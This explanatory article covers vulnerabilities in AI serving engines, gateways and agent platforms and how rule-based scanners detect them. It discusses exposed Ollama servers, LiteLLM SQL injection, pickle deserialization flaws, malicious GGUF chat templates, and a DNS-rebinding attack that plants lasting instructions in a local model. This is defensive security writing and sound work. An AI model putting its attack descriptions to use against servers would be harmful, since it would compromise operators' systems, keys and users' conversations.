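# Vulnerabilities in AI model serving engines and agent platforms, and how rule-based scanners find them

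## What are model serving engines, agent platforms and rule-based scanners?

A model serving engine loads an AI model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) and answers requests to run it, usually over a network. An agent platform hosts AI agents and connects a model to tools, data, credentials and commands. Organisations that want to run AI on their own machines install one or both, often from open-source projects such as vLLM, Ollama, Dify and Langflow. As with other network servers, operators leave these programs open to strangers, and programmers make mistakes that attackers exploit. A rule-based scanner searches for both problems by comparing what it observes, such as a server's reply or a version number, with a list of written conditions.

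*Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) dates the rise of this software to roughly the past two years and reports that individuals and small teams with limited security expertise often run it. The paper, from Tencent's Zhuque Lab, describes AI-Infra-Guard, an open-source scanner whose infrastructure rules cover 75 AI programs.

### One request through the stack

Suppose an employee asks a company's internal assistant which invoices are overdue. The employee types the question into a chat interface such as Open WebUI or AnythingLLM. These programs store past conversations and uploaded documents, so an intruder who gains access can read both.

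The interface passes the question to an agent platform. Dify and Langflow let people build an agent from blocks on a screen, while OpenClaw runs a personal assistant on the user's own machine. The platform adds instructions, controls which tools the model may use, and stores the passwords those tools need. Many platforms also run code as an ordinary feature, so an attacker's main aim at this step is to execute commands. *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability* (Arghire, 2026) reported on 1 September that attackers were using CVE-2026-0768, a Langflow flaw that lets a stranger run Python code on the server without logging in.

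To find the invoices, the agent needs access to the accounts database. It may get this through an MCP server, a program that offers tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol. The protocol is a common standard for discovering and calling tools. GitHub publishes an MCP server for code repositories, and the protocol's maintainers publish one for files. An intruder who controls an MCP server can do whatever its tools allow, such as read files, query databases and sometimes execute commands.

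The agent also needs a model, and many organisations send its requests through an AI gateway, a server that holds the keys for several model providers and passes requests to them. Examples include LiteLLM, Portkey and One API. An intruder who breaks into the gateway gains the provider keys and can run up bills on the owner's account. Yang and colleagues also warn that if someone plants malicious code in a widely used gateway library, every request will pass through that code.

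Requests that the gateway does not send to an outside provider go to the organisation's own serving engine, such as vLLM, SGLang or Ollama. According to *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (Hou, Han and colleagues, 2025), a stranger can delete or copy the models on an Ollama server that requires no password, and use its hardware for other work. Copying matters far more if the company trained the model on its own records than if the model is a free download. Serving engines can also leak conversations. vLLM caches intermediate results from earlier prompts to speed up later ones, and the paper cites research in which one user of a shared server reconstructed another's prompts from the cache's behaviour.

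The engine passes the arithmetic to a GPU, the processor that does the heavy computation. In larger installations, Ray or Kubeflow spreads the work over many machines. An attacker who breaks in can steal computing time, which is valuable because GPUs are expensive and useful for many kinds of work. Ray is also designed to run code its users submit, so an attacker who can reach an open Ray cluster can run commands on it.

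### Misconfigurations and known vulnerabilities

An intruder can get in at any of these steps through a bad setting or bad code. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary defines a bad setting, or *misconfiguration*, as an "incorrect or suboptimal configuration" that may lead to vulnerabilities. For scanning, it is more useful to define a misconfiguration narrowly, as a setting that leaves a system open even though its code works as designed. For instance, Ollama has no login of its own and by default accepts connections only from the machine it runs on. An operator who wants colleagues to reach it can set it to listen on every network address. If the machine has a public address and no firewall, anyone on the internet can then reach it too. A software update won't fix this because the program isn't broken. The operator has to restore the setting, block the port,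 or put a server that requires a password in front of Ollama.

A known vulnerability is a flaw in code that somebody has publicly reported. The LiteLLM gateway, for example, checks each caller's key by looking it up in a database. The CVE Program's *LiteLLM* (2026), the public record of CVE-2026-42208, explains that affected versions put the caller's text directly into the database query instead of passing it as a separate value. The database could therefore treat part of that text as an instruction, a flaw called SQL injection. An attacker who can reach the gateway needs no valid key to exploit it. According to the record, an attacker could read the database and might be able to change it, and could thereby gain access to the credentials the gateway manages. Operators were exposed until they installed version 1.83.7, even if they had configured everything correctly.

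The meaning of "vulnerability" varies. NIST's glossary says that NIST generally uses the word for both software flaws and configuration issues, so a "vulnerability scan" may look for either or both. The two leave different evidence for a scanner to find. A scanner can often recognize an open server from its reply, but a coding mistake usually leaves no outward sign except a version number.

### Advisories, CVE numbers and severity scores

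When a project fixes a flaw, it usually publishes an advisory, a notice that names the affected versions and the fix. LiteLLM's maintainers published theirs on GitHub. The flaw also receives a CVE ID, a public identifier that lets different parties be sure they are discussing the same one. According to *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*, a guide from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the ID is assigned by an authorised organisation, which can be a vendor, an open-source project or a research group. The ID stays reserved until the organisation fills in a record with a description and at least one reference.

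GitHub reserved the CVE number for the LiteLLM flaw on 25 April 2026. Red Hat, which added its own entry to the record, dates the public disclosure to 28 April, but the record did not appear until 8 May. In the ten days between disclosure and the record's publication, a defender could have learned of the flaw from LiteLLM's advisory but not from the CVE list, and a scanner that relied only on that list would have had no entry to match.

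Most records also carry a score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). In current versions, 7.0 to 8.9 counts as high and 9.0 or more as critical. The LiteLLM flaw is scored 9.3 by GitHub and 9.8 by Red Hat because GitHub used version 4.0 of the system and Red Hat used version 3.1. A score can also be high because information is missing. NIST's *Vulnerability Metrics* describes a practice of assuming the worst where a vendor withholds details, so a notice with no details at all scores 10.0. The same page says that "CVSS is not a measure of risk". CVSS measures how bad a successful attack would be and how easily someone could carry it out, but not whether anyone is attempting it.

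For many years, NIST added its own score and details such as lists of affected products to every record in its National Vulnerability Database. It stopped in April 2026, after submissions had grown by 263% between 2020 and 2025. NIST (2026) announced that it would add details only to records that meet its priority criteria and would no longer routinely score flaws that the submitter had already scored. The only score on NIST's *CVE-2026-42208 Detail* is therefore GitHub's.

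CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue lists flaws that are known to have been exploited. A flaw is added if it meets three conditions: it has a CVE ID, there is reliable evidence that someone has exploited it, and there is a clear remedy. An attack on a decoy server counts as exploitation, but scanning for the flaw or publishing code that demonstrates it does not. An Ollama server left open by its operator will not appear in the catalogue, however many strangers use it, because there is no flaw to assign a CVE ID to.

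CISA now regularly adds AI gateway flaws to its catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities. It added CVE-2026-42208, a flaw in the LiteLLM gateway, on the day the CVE record appeared and gave federal agencies three days to act. In June it added a second LiteLLM flaw, CVE-2026-42271, which The Hacker News (2026) describes as letting any logged-in user run commands on the gateway's host. Attackers exploited this flaw even though its severity score of 8.7 is below the critical range. eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports that by September CISA had added another batch, which included flaws in LiteLLM, the workflow engine Kestra, and Starlette, a Python web framework that many AI servers are built on.

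A CISA directive of 10 June 2026 freed US federal agencies from having to rank flaws by CVSS severity score. According to *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity* (Mascellino, 2026), agencies now weigh whether the system is publicly reachable, whether the flaw is in the KEV catalogue, whether an attacker can automate every step, and whether success brings partial or total control. The LiteLLM record already covers most of these factors. It lists exploitation as active, automation as possible and control as total. No public record shows whether a company's own gateway is reachable from outside, so the company has to check for itself, and a scan is one way to do so.

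### What a rule-based scanner does

The scanner probes each address on a list by sending ordinary requests and collecting the replies. It then checks each reply against fingerprints, which are rules for identifying a program from what it sends back, such as the title of Dify's web page. If one matches, the scanner sends another request to read the program's version. It then compares the program and version with its vulnerability rules and reports every rule that matches, along with the severity and recommended fix.

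Suppose a LiteLLM gateway reports its version as 1.82.0. The rule for CVE-2026-42208 contains a version predicate, which states the affected versions: at least 1.81.16 and below 1.83.7. The gateway matches this rule and the one for CVE-2026-42271, whose range starts at 1.74.2 and ends at the same fix. A gateway on version 1.80.0 would match only the second rule, and one on 1.83.7 would match neither. The scanner only compares the reported version with each range; it doesn't attack the gateway or examine the faulty code.

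AI-Infra-Guard stores its rules in plain text files, separate from the engine that evaluates them, so covering a new advisory requires a new rule but no new software. A few rules test for the exposure directly instead of checking the version, for instance by requesting a configuration file that should be private and checking whether the server returns it.

### Precision and recall

A scanner produces a false positive when it reports a problem that does not exist, and a false negative when it misses a real one. Precision is the share of its reports that are correct, and recall is the share of real problems that it reports.

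Suppose a company runs 100 LiteLLM gateways, 20 of which have a certain flaw. The scanner can read the version number on 80 of the 100. Sixteen of those 80 are in the affected range, but an engineer has fixed two of the sixteen by hand without changing the version number, so 14 are flawed. The other six flawed gateways are among the 20 whose version the scanner can't read. The scanner's designer can either leave those 20 out of its results or report them all as a precaution.

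| If the version is unreadable | Reports | Correct | False positives | False negatives | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report nothing | 16 | 14 | 2 | 6 | 88% | 70% |
| Report the flaw anyway | 36 | 20 | 16 | 0 | 56% | 100% |

Both policies are reasonable: a team with time to check 36 machines may prefer the second, while a team that already has too many alerts may prefer the first. Yang and colleagues say that AI-Infra-Guard reports the flaw even without a version, so that it misses no relevant advisory. They also credit rule matching with "near-zero false positives" on the signatures it encodes. That may well hold for recognising a program, but not for advisories reported without a version, as the lower row shows.

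Recall is also much harder to measure than precision. A defender can estimate precision by checking the scanner's reports one at a time. To estimate recall, they must know which flawed machines the scanner missed, which in practice requires a test set of machines already known to be flawed or sound.

### Why conventional scanners fit this software poorly

Scanners of this general design are decades old, and Yang and colleagues give three reasons why the existing ones do badly on AI software:

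- **Missing signatures.** The mainstream fingerprint databases predate these programs and largely lack entries for them, so a scanner may reach an Ollama server without recognising it.
- **Irregular versions.** Scanners expect version numbers that sort in order, but llama.cpp, another serving engine, labels its builds in the style of "b7824", and other projects ship development snapshots or a moving "latest" tag. A comparison that assumes ordinary numbering fails on these or gives the wrong answer.
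- **Different dominant risks.** Classical web scanners look for injection and similar coding flaws, whereas the commonest serious problems in AI software are missing logins and leaked credentials.

The argument about signatures was already weakening in 2025. Hou and colleagues found 15 kinds of AI server through FOFA, a general-purpose search engine for internet-connected machines, although they had to compile the identifying features and write the queries themselves. The argument about risks fits open servers better than it fits the KEV catalogue, because the LiteLLM flaws that CISA listed in May and June 2026 were an SQL injection and a command injection, both classic coding mistakes.

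## Which settings leave these systems open to strangers, and how common are they?

Misconfigurations in AI servers are usually settings that were harmless on a private machine but became unsafe when someone connected it to a wider network. Hou and colleagues blame developers who assume the local environment is trusted and operators who assume a local service is safe.

### Listening on every network address

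A server program set to listen at the network address 127.0.0.1, known as localhost, accepts requests only from programs on the same machine. If it is set to 0.0.0.0, it accepts requests at all of the machine's addresses, including any public one.

According to Ollama's documentation, the program by default accepts connections only from the same machine, at address 127.0.0.1 and port 11434. A port is a numbered entry point that lets several programs share one address. An operator can change the address with the OLLAMA_HOST setting. Hou and colleagues contradict the documentation, writing that Ollama exposes its interface publicly by default.

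Docker, which runs programs in containers kept apart from the rest of the machine, may explain part of the confusion. Ollama's example command for Docker publishes port 11434, and Docker makes a published port reachable from outside the machine unless the operator restricts it (Cornelißen, 2026, *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren*). An operator who copies this command and blocks the port with ufw, a common Linux firewall tool, can still be running an open server, because Docker routes the traffic around ufw. Operators can prevent this by publishing the port on 127.0.0.1 only and updating Docker, since versions before 28.0.0 could still let in machines on the same local network.

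Software built on top of Ollama can also undo the safe default. Digital Matters' *Local AI Agent Security* (2026) reports that NemoClaw, an NVIDIA wrapper for running agents with a local model, set Ollama to listen on 0.0.0.0 with no authentication. Even a machine without a public address was at risk. The Hacker News' *A Malicious Webpage Could Poison Your Local AI Model Behind NVIDIA NemoClaw* (2026) describes how a web page could reach the server through DNS rebinding, which makes the visitor's browser treat a local server as part of the attacker's site. The page could then plant lasting instructions in the model. This exposure has a CVE number, CVE-2026-65105, because the setting came with a product rather than being chosen by an operator.

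A program can also be reachable without listening on every address. Hou and colleagues found 17 servers running ComfyUI, an image-generation program, that exposed details of their hardware and setup to strangers. About 41% listened on 0.0.0.0 without a login. The others were presumably reachable another way, such as through a proxy or tunnel that forwards outside requests to localhost.

### No login, or a login that everybody knows

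Attackers already take advantage of Ollama's missing login. Sysdig describes one who found an open server and used it to run a hacking tool.

Users have repeatedly asked Ollama to add a login. LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026) reports that a contributor submitted working code for password protection in September 2024. Ollama's founder rejected it and recommended putting a proxy, a server that screens requests, in front of Ollama. Further requests in 2025 got the same answer. The founder argued that organisations set up logins in many different ways, so Ollama should focus on serving models and leave access control to established proxy programs. Ray's developers took a similar position and disputed that its missing authentication was a vulnerability.

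The argument is reasonable for a company that already runs such a proxy, but weaker for an individual who has never configured one. Cornelißen notes that the proxy example in Ollama's documentation only forwards requests, and the operator has to add the login. The same is true of its examples for the tunnel services ngrok and Cloudflare Tunnel. TechRadar's *Over 175,000 publicly exposed Ollama AI servers discovered worldwide* attributes the problem to user misconfiguration. Users can fix it, but they can also easily make the mistake by following the documentation's examples.

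A login also needs encryption, or anyone who can observe the traffic can read the password. Hou and colleagues found 129,811 services, over 40% of their total, reachable over unencrypted HTTP.

Other programs have a login that the operator never sets up properly. LiteLLM protects its administrative functions with a key. The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways Accepted the Example "sk-1234" Admin* (2026) reports that the security company Wiz tried the project's example key on 3,074 exposed gateways, and 294 of them, almost 10%, accepted it. The key gave access to the gateway's provider keys, and in Wiz's tests it also opened a route into cloud accounts. A scanner can't detect this problem from a version number and can confirm it only by trying the key, which needs the owner's permission. Operators can fix it by setting a long random key and replacing every provider key the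 gateway held.

A missing login can also make a software flaw much worse. The Hacker News' *Critical Bifrost AI Gateway Flaw Lets Attackers Run Commands Without Credentials* (2026) covers CVE-2026-90898, which lets strangers run commands on the Bifrost gateway if the operator has disabled authentication for its management functions. Version transports/v2.1.0 fixes the flaw. A rule that checks only the version would flag every older copy, including those with authentication still enabled.

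### Management functions on the same port as the model

Ollama uses the same port for questions to a model and for commands that download, copy, delete or create models. An operator who opens the port so that colleagues can ask questions also lets them run those commands.

Hou and colleagues sent requests for each function to a sample of 384 Ollama services and recorded how many responded:

| Function | Services that responded |
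|---|---|
| List the models | 75% |
| Download a model to the server | 67% |
| Generate text | 57% |
| Upload a model from the server | 54% |
| Delete a model | 28% |
| Copy a model | 21% |
| Create a model | 9% |
| Report Ollama's version | 2% |

The lower rates seem more likely to reflect how the researchers built their requests, or what they counted as a response, than the researchers' interpretation, which is that operators have partly locked their servers down. Ollama has no separate permissions for separate functions. A proxy could block some of them, but it would be odd for so many operators to hide the version number and leave the model list open. The researchers also say they sent only non-destructive, read-only requests, so a response to "delete" cannot mean that a model was deleted. The table is best read as a rough guide to which functions strangers could reach.

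Letting strangers create models may be more serious than letting them delete models, because an owner soon notices a missing model. *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* warns that a stranger can create models with their own instructions, and so change what a model does without the owner noticing. A server with no models can also be at risk. Tailscale cites a survey by Cisco's Talos security team in which about 80% of the exposed Ollama servers had no models available but would still accept uploads.

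A proxy can block access to the controls by forwarding only the requests that ordinary users need. Cornelißen also recommends limiting the server's outgoing connections to the model libraries it uses, so that an attempt to load a model from an unknown address fails.

### Settings and credential files on the web

Gateways and agent platforms often read their passwords and provider keys from a settings file in the program's folder. If an operator sets a web server to publish that folder, anyone can download the file by requesting it by name. The same can happen with a backup copy or a log. These files may contain working keys for the services behind the AI program, so an intruder may not need to break into the program itself. Operators should keep such files outside any published folder. If one has leaked, they also need to replace the keys, since deleting the file doesn't remove copies already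 made.

Hou and colleagues could not measure how common such leaks are, because they sent only requests listed in each program's official documentation, and those do not include requests for stray settings files. They did find documented functions that reveal too much. For example, llama.cpp's model list can include the full path of each model file on the server's disk.

### More privileges than the program needs

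Excessive privileges increase the damage an intruder can do, although they don't provide a way in. A container normally limits that damage, but an operator can remove much of this protection by running the program as root (the administrator account), sharing the machine's folders with the container, or giving the container access to Docker's controls. An intruder with access to those controls can start a new container with any permissions and so take control of the machine.

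Agent platforms are hard to secure because users want them to act on the machine. *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenClaw as a single background program with system-level access that takes instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. It argues that the choices that made OpenClaw easy for non-technical people to use also created its most serious vulnerabilities. None of the eight agent platforms it compares both runs on the user's own machine and has enterprise-grade security. Running an agent in a separate user account or virtual machine, with access only to the folders a task needs, reduces the potential damage but also limits what the agent can do.

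Internet surveys rarely detect that a container is misconfigured to run as root, because it sends the same replies as one with few privileges. A scanner has to inspect the machine or its configuration files to find the problem.

### What internet surveys have found

In April 2025, Hou and colleagues searched FOFA, an index of machines that FOFA has contacted, for features such as a program's usual port, its page title or a phrase in its reply. They found 320,102 services, almost half of them Ollama, and checked some of the results by hand. They then sampled services for most of the programs and sent them requests without credentials.

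Of 384 sampled Ollama services, 309 (80.47%) responded, compared with 10 of 362 (2.76%) for vLLM. If the Ollama sample was random, its response rate has a margin of error of about four percentage points, and roughly 125,000 of the 155,423 servers in the index would respond. vLLM also requires no key unless the operator sets one, so its lower rate is not evidence that it is safer by default. Its operators may more often put a proxy in front of it, or the query may have picked up many pages that were not vLLM servers.

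A survey by the company Mysterium VPN found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints (Paganini, *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem*, September 2026). Only 2% had an HTTP authentication gate, which requires credentials before the server responds. Some of the other 98% may still have required a login, because a chat interface such as Open WebUI can show its page to everyone and ask for a password there, which a test for HTTP gates could miss.

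The security company Rapid7 looked for signs that strangers had used such servers. On 10 November 2026, it found 7,675 open Ollama servers and read their lists of models without sending any prompts. Cornelißen reports that 4,209 servers, or 54.8%, had entries that Rapid7 interpreted as traces of outsiders. On 3,091 servers, these entries included marker names, some of which contained the server's own address. On 1,817, someone had loaded a model from a bare numerical address. Some markers dated from June and were still there in November.

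Some of these traces are stronger evidence of intrusion than others. An owner has little reason to install a model named after a probe and the server's own address. But 1,190 servers listed names such as "gpt-4o". These are probably small models under false names, which an owner might use to work with software that requires them. The lists can also miss intrusions, because an intruder can delete an entry.

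Fifty-five servers had entries with encoded paths to password files, cloud settings and, on ten servers, Ollama's private key. The entries indicate which files the intruders wanted, but not whether they got them. The method resembled an exploit for a flaw that Ollama fixed in version 0.1.34, but Rapid7 did not know which versions the servers ran.

About 79% of the servers also listed a model that runs in Ollama's paid cloud service. If the owner had signed in, a stranger could use the owner's account without exploiting any flaw. Rapid7 could not tell how many owners had signed in.

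An agent platform's popularity on GitHub is a poor guide to how many copies are open to strangers. OpenClaw had more than 360,000 stars by late April 2026, according to Li and colleagues, but people can star a project as a bookmark without installing it, and strangers can't necessarily reach the copies that are installed.

### Why the totals disagree

Counts of exposed Ollama servers differ by a factor of more than 100. The Talos survey found the fewest. The largest count, 175,000, comes from SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, and Censys, which scans the internet. OffSeq's *Researchers Find 175,000 Publicly Exposed Ollama AI Servers Across 130 Countries* describes it as a count of unique hosts on cloud and home networks.

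| Survey | What it counted | Ollama total |
|---|---|---|
| SentinelLABS and Censys | Unique hosts | 175,000 |
| Hou and colleagues, April 2025 | Entries in FOFA's index | 155,423 |
| LeakIX, February 2026 | Exposed instances | about 12,000 |
| Rapid7, 10 November 2026 | Open servers on one day | 7,675 |
| Cisco Talos | Endpoints found through Shodan, another search engine | just over 1,100 |

Hou's survey and Rapid7's used different methods, so the 95% lower figure in Rapid7's does not show that exposure fell. *Censys Finds AI/LLM Tool Exposures Up More Than 60%* (Underhill, 2026) reports a rise over nine months.

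Part of the gap comes from counting indexed machines instead of responding ones, because an index keeps entries for servers that have closed or moved. But about 80% of the Ollama entries in Hou's sample still responded, which implies about 125,000 servers, 16 times Rapid7's total. Surveys that add up addresses over months can also count one machine repeatedly, because home connections often change their addresses. A single-day scan mostly avoids this.

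Fingerprints also differ in how reliably they identify a program. Hou and colleagues list 28,445 instances of Jan, a desktop chat program, which they identified by port 3000 and the word "Jan" in the page title. "Jan" is also a first name and a short form of January, so the query could have matched unrelated websites. Only 5 of the 380 sampled entries responded to requests for the program's functions. Either false matches or good protection could explain that low rate, and the paper does not distinguish between them.

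Duplicates are harder to recognise. Hou and colleagues found 6,206 instances under one domain name, on two network addresses. They attribute such clusters to automated hosting, in which an operator starts thousands of copies of the same prepared package. As evidence, they note that the clusters contain a few programs, such as ComfyUI, Jan and vLLM, often with default settings.

Other explanations fit these facts at least as well. If a server gives the same reply to any name under its domain, an index can record each name as a separate service. A decoy server that researchers set up to attract attackers could also imitate several AI programs on many ports. Jan and vLLM had very low response rates in the samples, as one would expect if many of their entries were not working copies. A researcher could test the first explanation by requesting a made-up name under the domain. If the usual page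 came back, the researcher could not infer the number of servers from the number of names.

Some servers that look open are decoys. *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) describes 14 that imitate badly configured LiteLLM, vLLM and Ollama servers. They received 426,832 requests from 11,312 addresses in four weeks, and about three quarters of the requests only took inventory, for example by asking for model lists or versions. A survey that only takes inventory will count a convincing decoy as an open server. According to Ransomfeed's *I server Ollama esposti mostrano segni di attività non autorizzate*, Rapid7 warned that exposure statistics should leave out likely decoys. Decoys can also inflate the share of servers that appear compromised, because they exist to attract intruders, and Lenhard's received their first malicious request within five hours.

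## Which software flaws recur in model serving engines?

A correctly configured engine can still have flaws in its code. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) describes how an intruder exploited a remote code execution flaw in SGLang, which let them run their own commands on the company's servers. The intruder moved from one inference server to other internal systems, where they downloaded account details of about 100 users and the chat histories, settings and logs of 18 agents. The logs also exposed two customers' API keys. On 8 November the intruder could have watched requests as the server processed them, including those sent in a confidential mode.

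The same few kinds of mistake recur across model serving engines. Ferris (2026), in *vLLM Patches Unauth Memory DoS in 0.25.0*, blames the assumption that only trusted people will call these programs. Hou and colleagues blame the same assumption for open servers. It explains unprotected ports and controls well, but not malicious model files, which can harm an engine that no stranger can reach.

### Worker processes that run the data they receive

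A large model often does not fit on one GPU, so a serving engine starts several worker processes, sometimes on different machines, and gives each a share of the work. The workers constantly exchange requests and results as Python objects. The sender has to turn each object into bytes (serialization), and the receiver rebuilds the object from them (deserialization).

Python's built-in format for this is called pickle. A pickle is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, which can include calling a named function with given arguments, because some objects can't be rebuilt any other way. Python follows the instructions as it reads them, before the receiving program can inspect the result. Anyone who can send a pickle to a worker can therefore make it call a function that runs system commands. A format such as JSON holds only data, such as text, numbers and lists, so reading it doesn't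 call functions chosen by the sender.

Programmers use pickle because it handles almost any Python object in one line of code. The Python version of ZeroMQ, a messaging library common in serving engines, makes this even easier with recv_pyobj(), a function that receives a message from the network and unpickles it. This becomes dangerous as soon as anything other than the workers can reach the port.

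In November 2025, Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ* reported this combination in six AI programs. The company had first noticed it in 2024 in Llama Stack, Meta's framework for building on its Llama models, and then searched other projects for the same pattern. The Hacker News lists how far each had got with a repair:

| Program | CVE | What the maintainers did |
|---|---|---|
| Meta Llama Stack | CVE-2024-50050 | Replaced pickle with JSON |
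| vLLM | CVE-2025-30165 | Made a newer engine (V1) the default and left the old one unrepaired |
| NVIDIA TensorRT-LLM | CVE-2025-23254 | Added a check on the sender, in version 0.18.2 |
| Modular Max Server | CVE-2025-60455 | Replaced pickle with msgpack, a compact data-only format |
| Microsoft Sarathi-Serve | None | Nothing |
| SGLang | None at the time | Made incomplete fixes |

Oligo Security attributes the spread to copied code. The evidence is strong for some engines. The vulnerable file in SGLang opens with the comment "Adapted from vLLM", and Max Server borrowed from both. The evidence that all the others copied from Meta is weaker. Programmers at NVIDIA or Microsoft could have picked the same convenient function without having seen Meta's code, especially since, as Oligo Security notes, documentation rarely warns about it. Either way, a published flaw of this kind in one engine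 is a reason for defenders to check related engines.

Some repairs protect better than others. Replacing pickle with a data-only format removes the flaw. NVIDIA kept pickle and added an HMAC, a code that the sender computes from the message and a shared secret key. Workers reject messages without a valid code, but an intruder who obtains the key can still attack every worker. vLLM changed its default engine, which protected operators who kept the default. An operator who switched back to the old engine would have restored the flaw, and the version number would not have revealed it.

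SGLang filters pickle data instead of replacing pickle, and an attacker can bypass the filter. Its ShadowMQ flaws eventually received three CVE numbers: CVE-2026-3059, CVE-2026-3060 and CVE-2026-3989. A contributor proposed sending the affected messages through the project's existing filter, which checks each function a pickle names against lists of permitted and forbidden functions. On 30 July 2026 CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the disclosure of flaws, published note VU#281278 on six more problems in SGLang. One of them, CVE-2026-15969, gets past the filter because its list of forbidden functions is incomplete. Such a list has to cover every dangerous function in Python and in every installed library, because an attacker needs only one that is missing. This flaw was also easier to reach than the earlier ones. It was in a function of SGLang's ordinary web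 interface that loads LoRA adapters, small add-ons that adjust a model's behaviour, so keeping the internal ports private did not protect against it.

By then SGLang's maintainers had begun moving from pickle to msgpack, but SGLANG_USE_PICKLE_IPC, the setting that controls whether processes use pickle to exchange data, was still on by default. CERT/CC advised operators to turn it off.

The same kinds of flaws have kept appearing since they were publicized. In September, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-90919* (2026) recorded unsafe deserialization in LightLLM, another serving engine. In October, The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) covered a flaw in LMCache, a caching program that works alongside serving engines. The problem was again an exposed internal port.

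Operators can protect themselves without waiting for a patch by making internal ports listen only on a private network address, but many have not. Oligo Security searched the internet for the bytes that begin every ZeroMQ connection and found thousands of open, unencrypted ports, some of which clearly belonged to production AI servers. A scanner can run the same test, but a match shows only that the port uses ZeroMQ, a messaging library with many uses outside AI. It doesn't show whether the program behind the port reads its messages with pickle.

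### Model files that contain code

Operators download models from public libraries such as Hugging Face and tend to treat them as data, but a model file can hold more than weights. GGUF, a popular format for running models on modest hardware, also stores the model's chat template, which arranges a conversation into the exact layout the model saw in training. For instance, the template marks where the user's message ends and the reply should begin.

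A chat template is a small program written in Jinja2, a language that web developers use to fill in pages. Jinja2 has loops, conditions and access to Python objects. A template expression can reach Python's internals from an ordinary object, and through them the operating system. Jinja2 has a sandboxed mode that blocks those routes, but the programmer has to choose it.

SGLang has a flaw in its reranking feature, which sorts documents by their relevance to a query. CERT/CC disclosed it as CVE-2026-5760 on 20 April 2026. If an operator loads a malicious GGUF file, the next suitable request to /v1/rerank makes the server fill in the file's template and run whatever code its author put there.

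Unusually, this attack depends on the operator choosing to load the attacker's model. Once the file is loaded, a colleague's routine request can trigger the malicious code. A firewall around the reranking function therefore helps less than it would against most flaws, and care over where models come from helps more. In MITRE's official record, *CVE-2026-5760* (2026), CISA scores the flaw 9.8 and marks it as needing no user action, although someone must first load the attacker's model.

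The fix is to render templates in sandboxed mode. CERT/CC got no reply from the maintainers, and its note, last revised on 27 April, still reports no patch. SGLang merged one on 29 April. Wiz's *CVE-2026-5760* lists 0.5.11 as the first fixed version.

The official record for CVE-2026-5760 would have been hard to turn into a scanning rule. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-5760* (2026) preserves the record's first edition, which gave the affected version as "0.59", apparently a slip for 0.5.9. The current edition gives "8f3097e", the label of one particular state of the source code. Such labels have no order, so a scanner can't tell from this one whether version 0.5.10 is affected. A usable rule needs the range "below 0.5.11", which has to come from another source.

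Other engines had this problem before SGLang. The Hacker News connects it with CVE-2024-34359 in llama-cpp-python, a Python package for running llama.cpp, and CVE-2025-61620 in vLLM. The maintainers of both had fixed the flaw in their own code before SGLang's became known.

Weight files can also contain code. PyTorch, which most of these engines are built on, has traditionally saved weights as pickles, often in files ending in .bin. Its loader has a safe option that accepts only weights. CVE-2026-15976, another of the flaws in CERT/CC's July note, occurs because SGLang's function for swapping in new weights can fall back to loading with that option off. An attacker who gets the server to load a malicious repository can then run code on the server.

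A serving engine can also execute part of a request as code. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-111391* (2026) describes an SGLang function that evaluated a filter expression as Python, which let remote attackers run their own Python code. The function was present from version 0.5.10 to 0.5.22.

### Memory errors in media and model readers

Serving engines are prone to overflows and out-of-bounds reads because they accept complicated files from callers. Most of the code that users see in an engine is Python, which checks every memory access. The parts that decode images and video or do arithmetic on weights are usually in C or C++, which are faster but leave that checking to the programmer. If a check is missing, a malformed file can make the program write past the memory it set aside (an overflow), which can let an attacker take over the program. The file can also make the program read past that memory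 (an out-of-bounds read) and reveal other data.

CVE-2026-22778 in vLLM combines two flaws. First, when a caller sent an invalid image, Python's imaging library reported an error that included a memory address, and vLLM returned the message to the caller. Second, a decoder for the JPEG2000 image format had an overflow. Miggo's *CVE-2026-22778* locates the overflow in FFmpeg, a video library bundled with OpenCV, the image-processing package that vLLM used to open videos. Updating the machine's own copy of FFmpeg would presumably not have helped, since OpenCV includes a separate copy.

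The leaked address matters because operating systems place a program's data at random positions in memory each time it starts. An attacker who exploits an overflow can overwrite memory but doesn't know which address to target. According to the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), the leak cuts the number of guesses needed from 4 billion to about eight.

GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026) lists vLLM versions from 0.8.3 up to, but not including, 0.14.1 as affected. Only servers running a video model are vulnerable, so a rule that checks only the version will flag many text-model servers that are not vulnerable. An API key does not protect the vulnerable servers, because a vLLM function processed the request before checking the key. An operator who relies on the key may therefore wrongly dismiss a correct warning.

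Version 0.14.1 fixes the flaw for anyone who installs vLLM directly from the vLLM project. Red Hat also ships vLLM inside its products and numbers its fixed builds differently. One is numbered 1772160593, which looks like a build time in seconds and can't be compared with 0.14.1. Red Hat was still adding references to its updates on 29 June, almost five months after the flaw became public.

Ollama had an out-of-bounds read, CVE-2026-7482. A GGUF file records the size and starting position of each block of weights, and Ollama used those figures without checking them against the file's actual length. If they described more data than the file held, Ollama read into neighbouring memory while converting the model to a smaller number format. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-7482* (2026), a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, that memory could hold API keys, system prompts and other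 users' conversations. Ollama wrote the extra data into the converted model, which a caller could then have it upload to their own server.

Ollama is written in Go, a language that normally prevents such reads. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-36799 · Ollama · Ollama* (2026) explains that the reader used Go's "unsafe" package, which skips the usual checks. An engine that handles large files at speed can therefore have this class of flaw even if it is written in a safe language.

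The attack requires access to Ollama's functions for creating and uploading models. Anyone who can reach an open Ollama port has that access. A proxy that forwards only chat requests would have blocked the attack, even on an old version.

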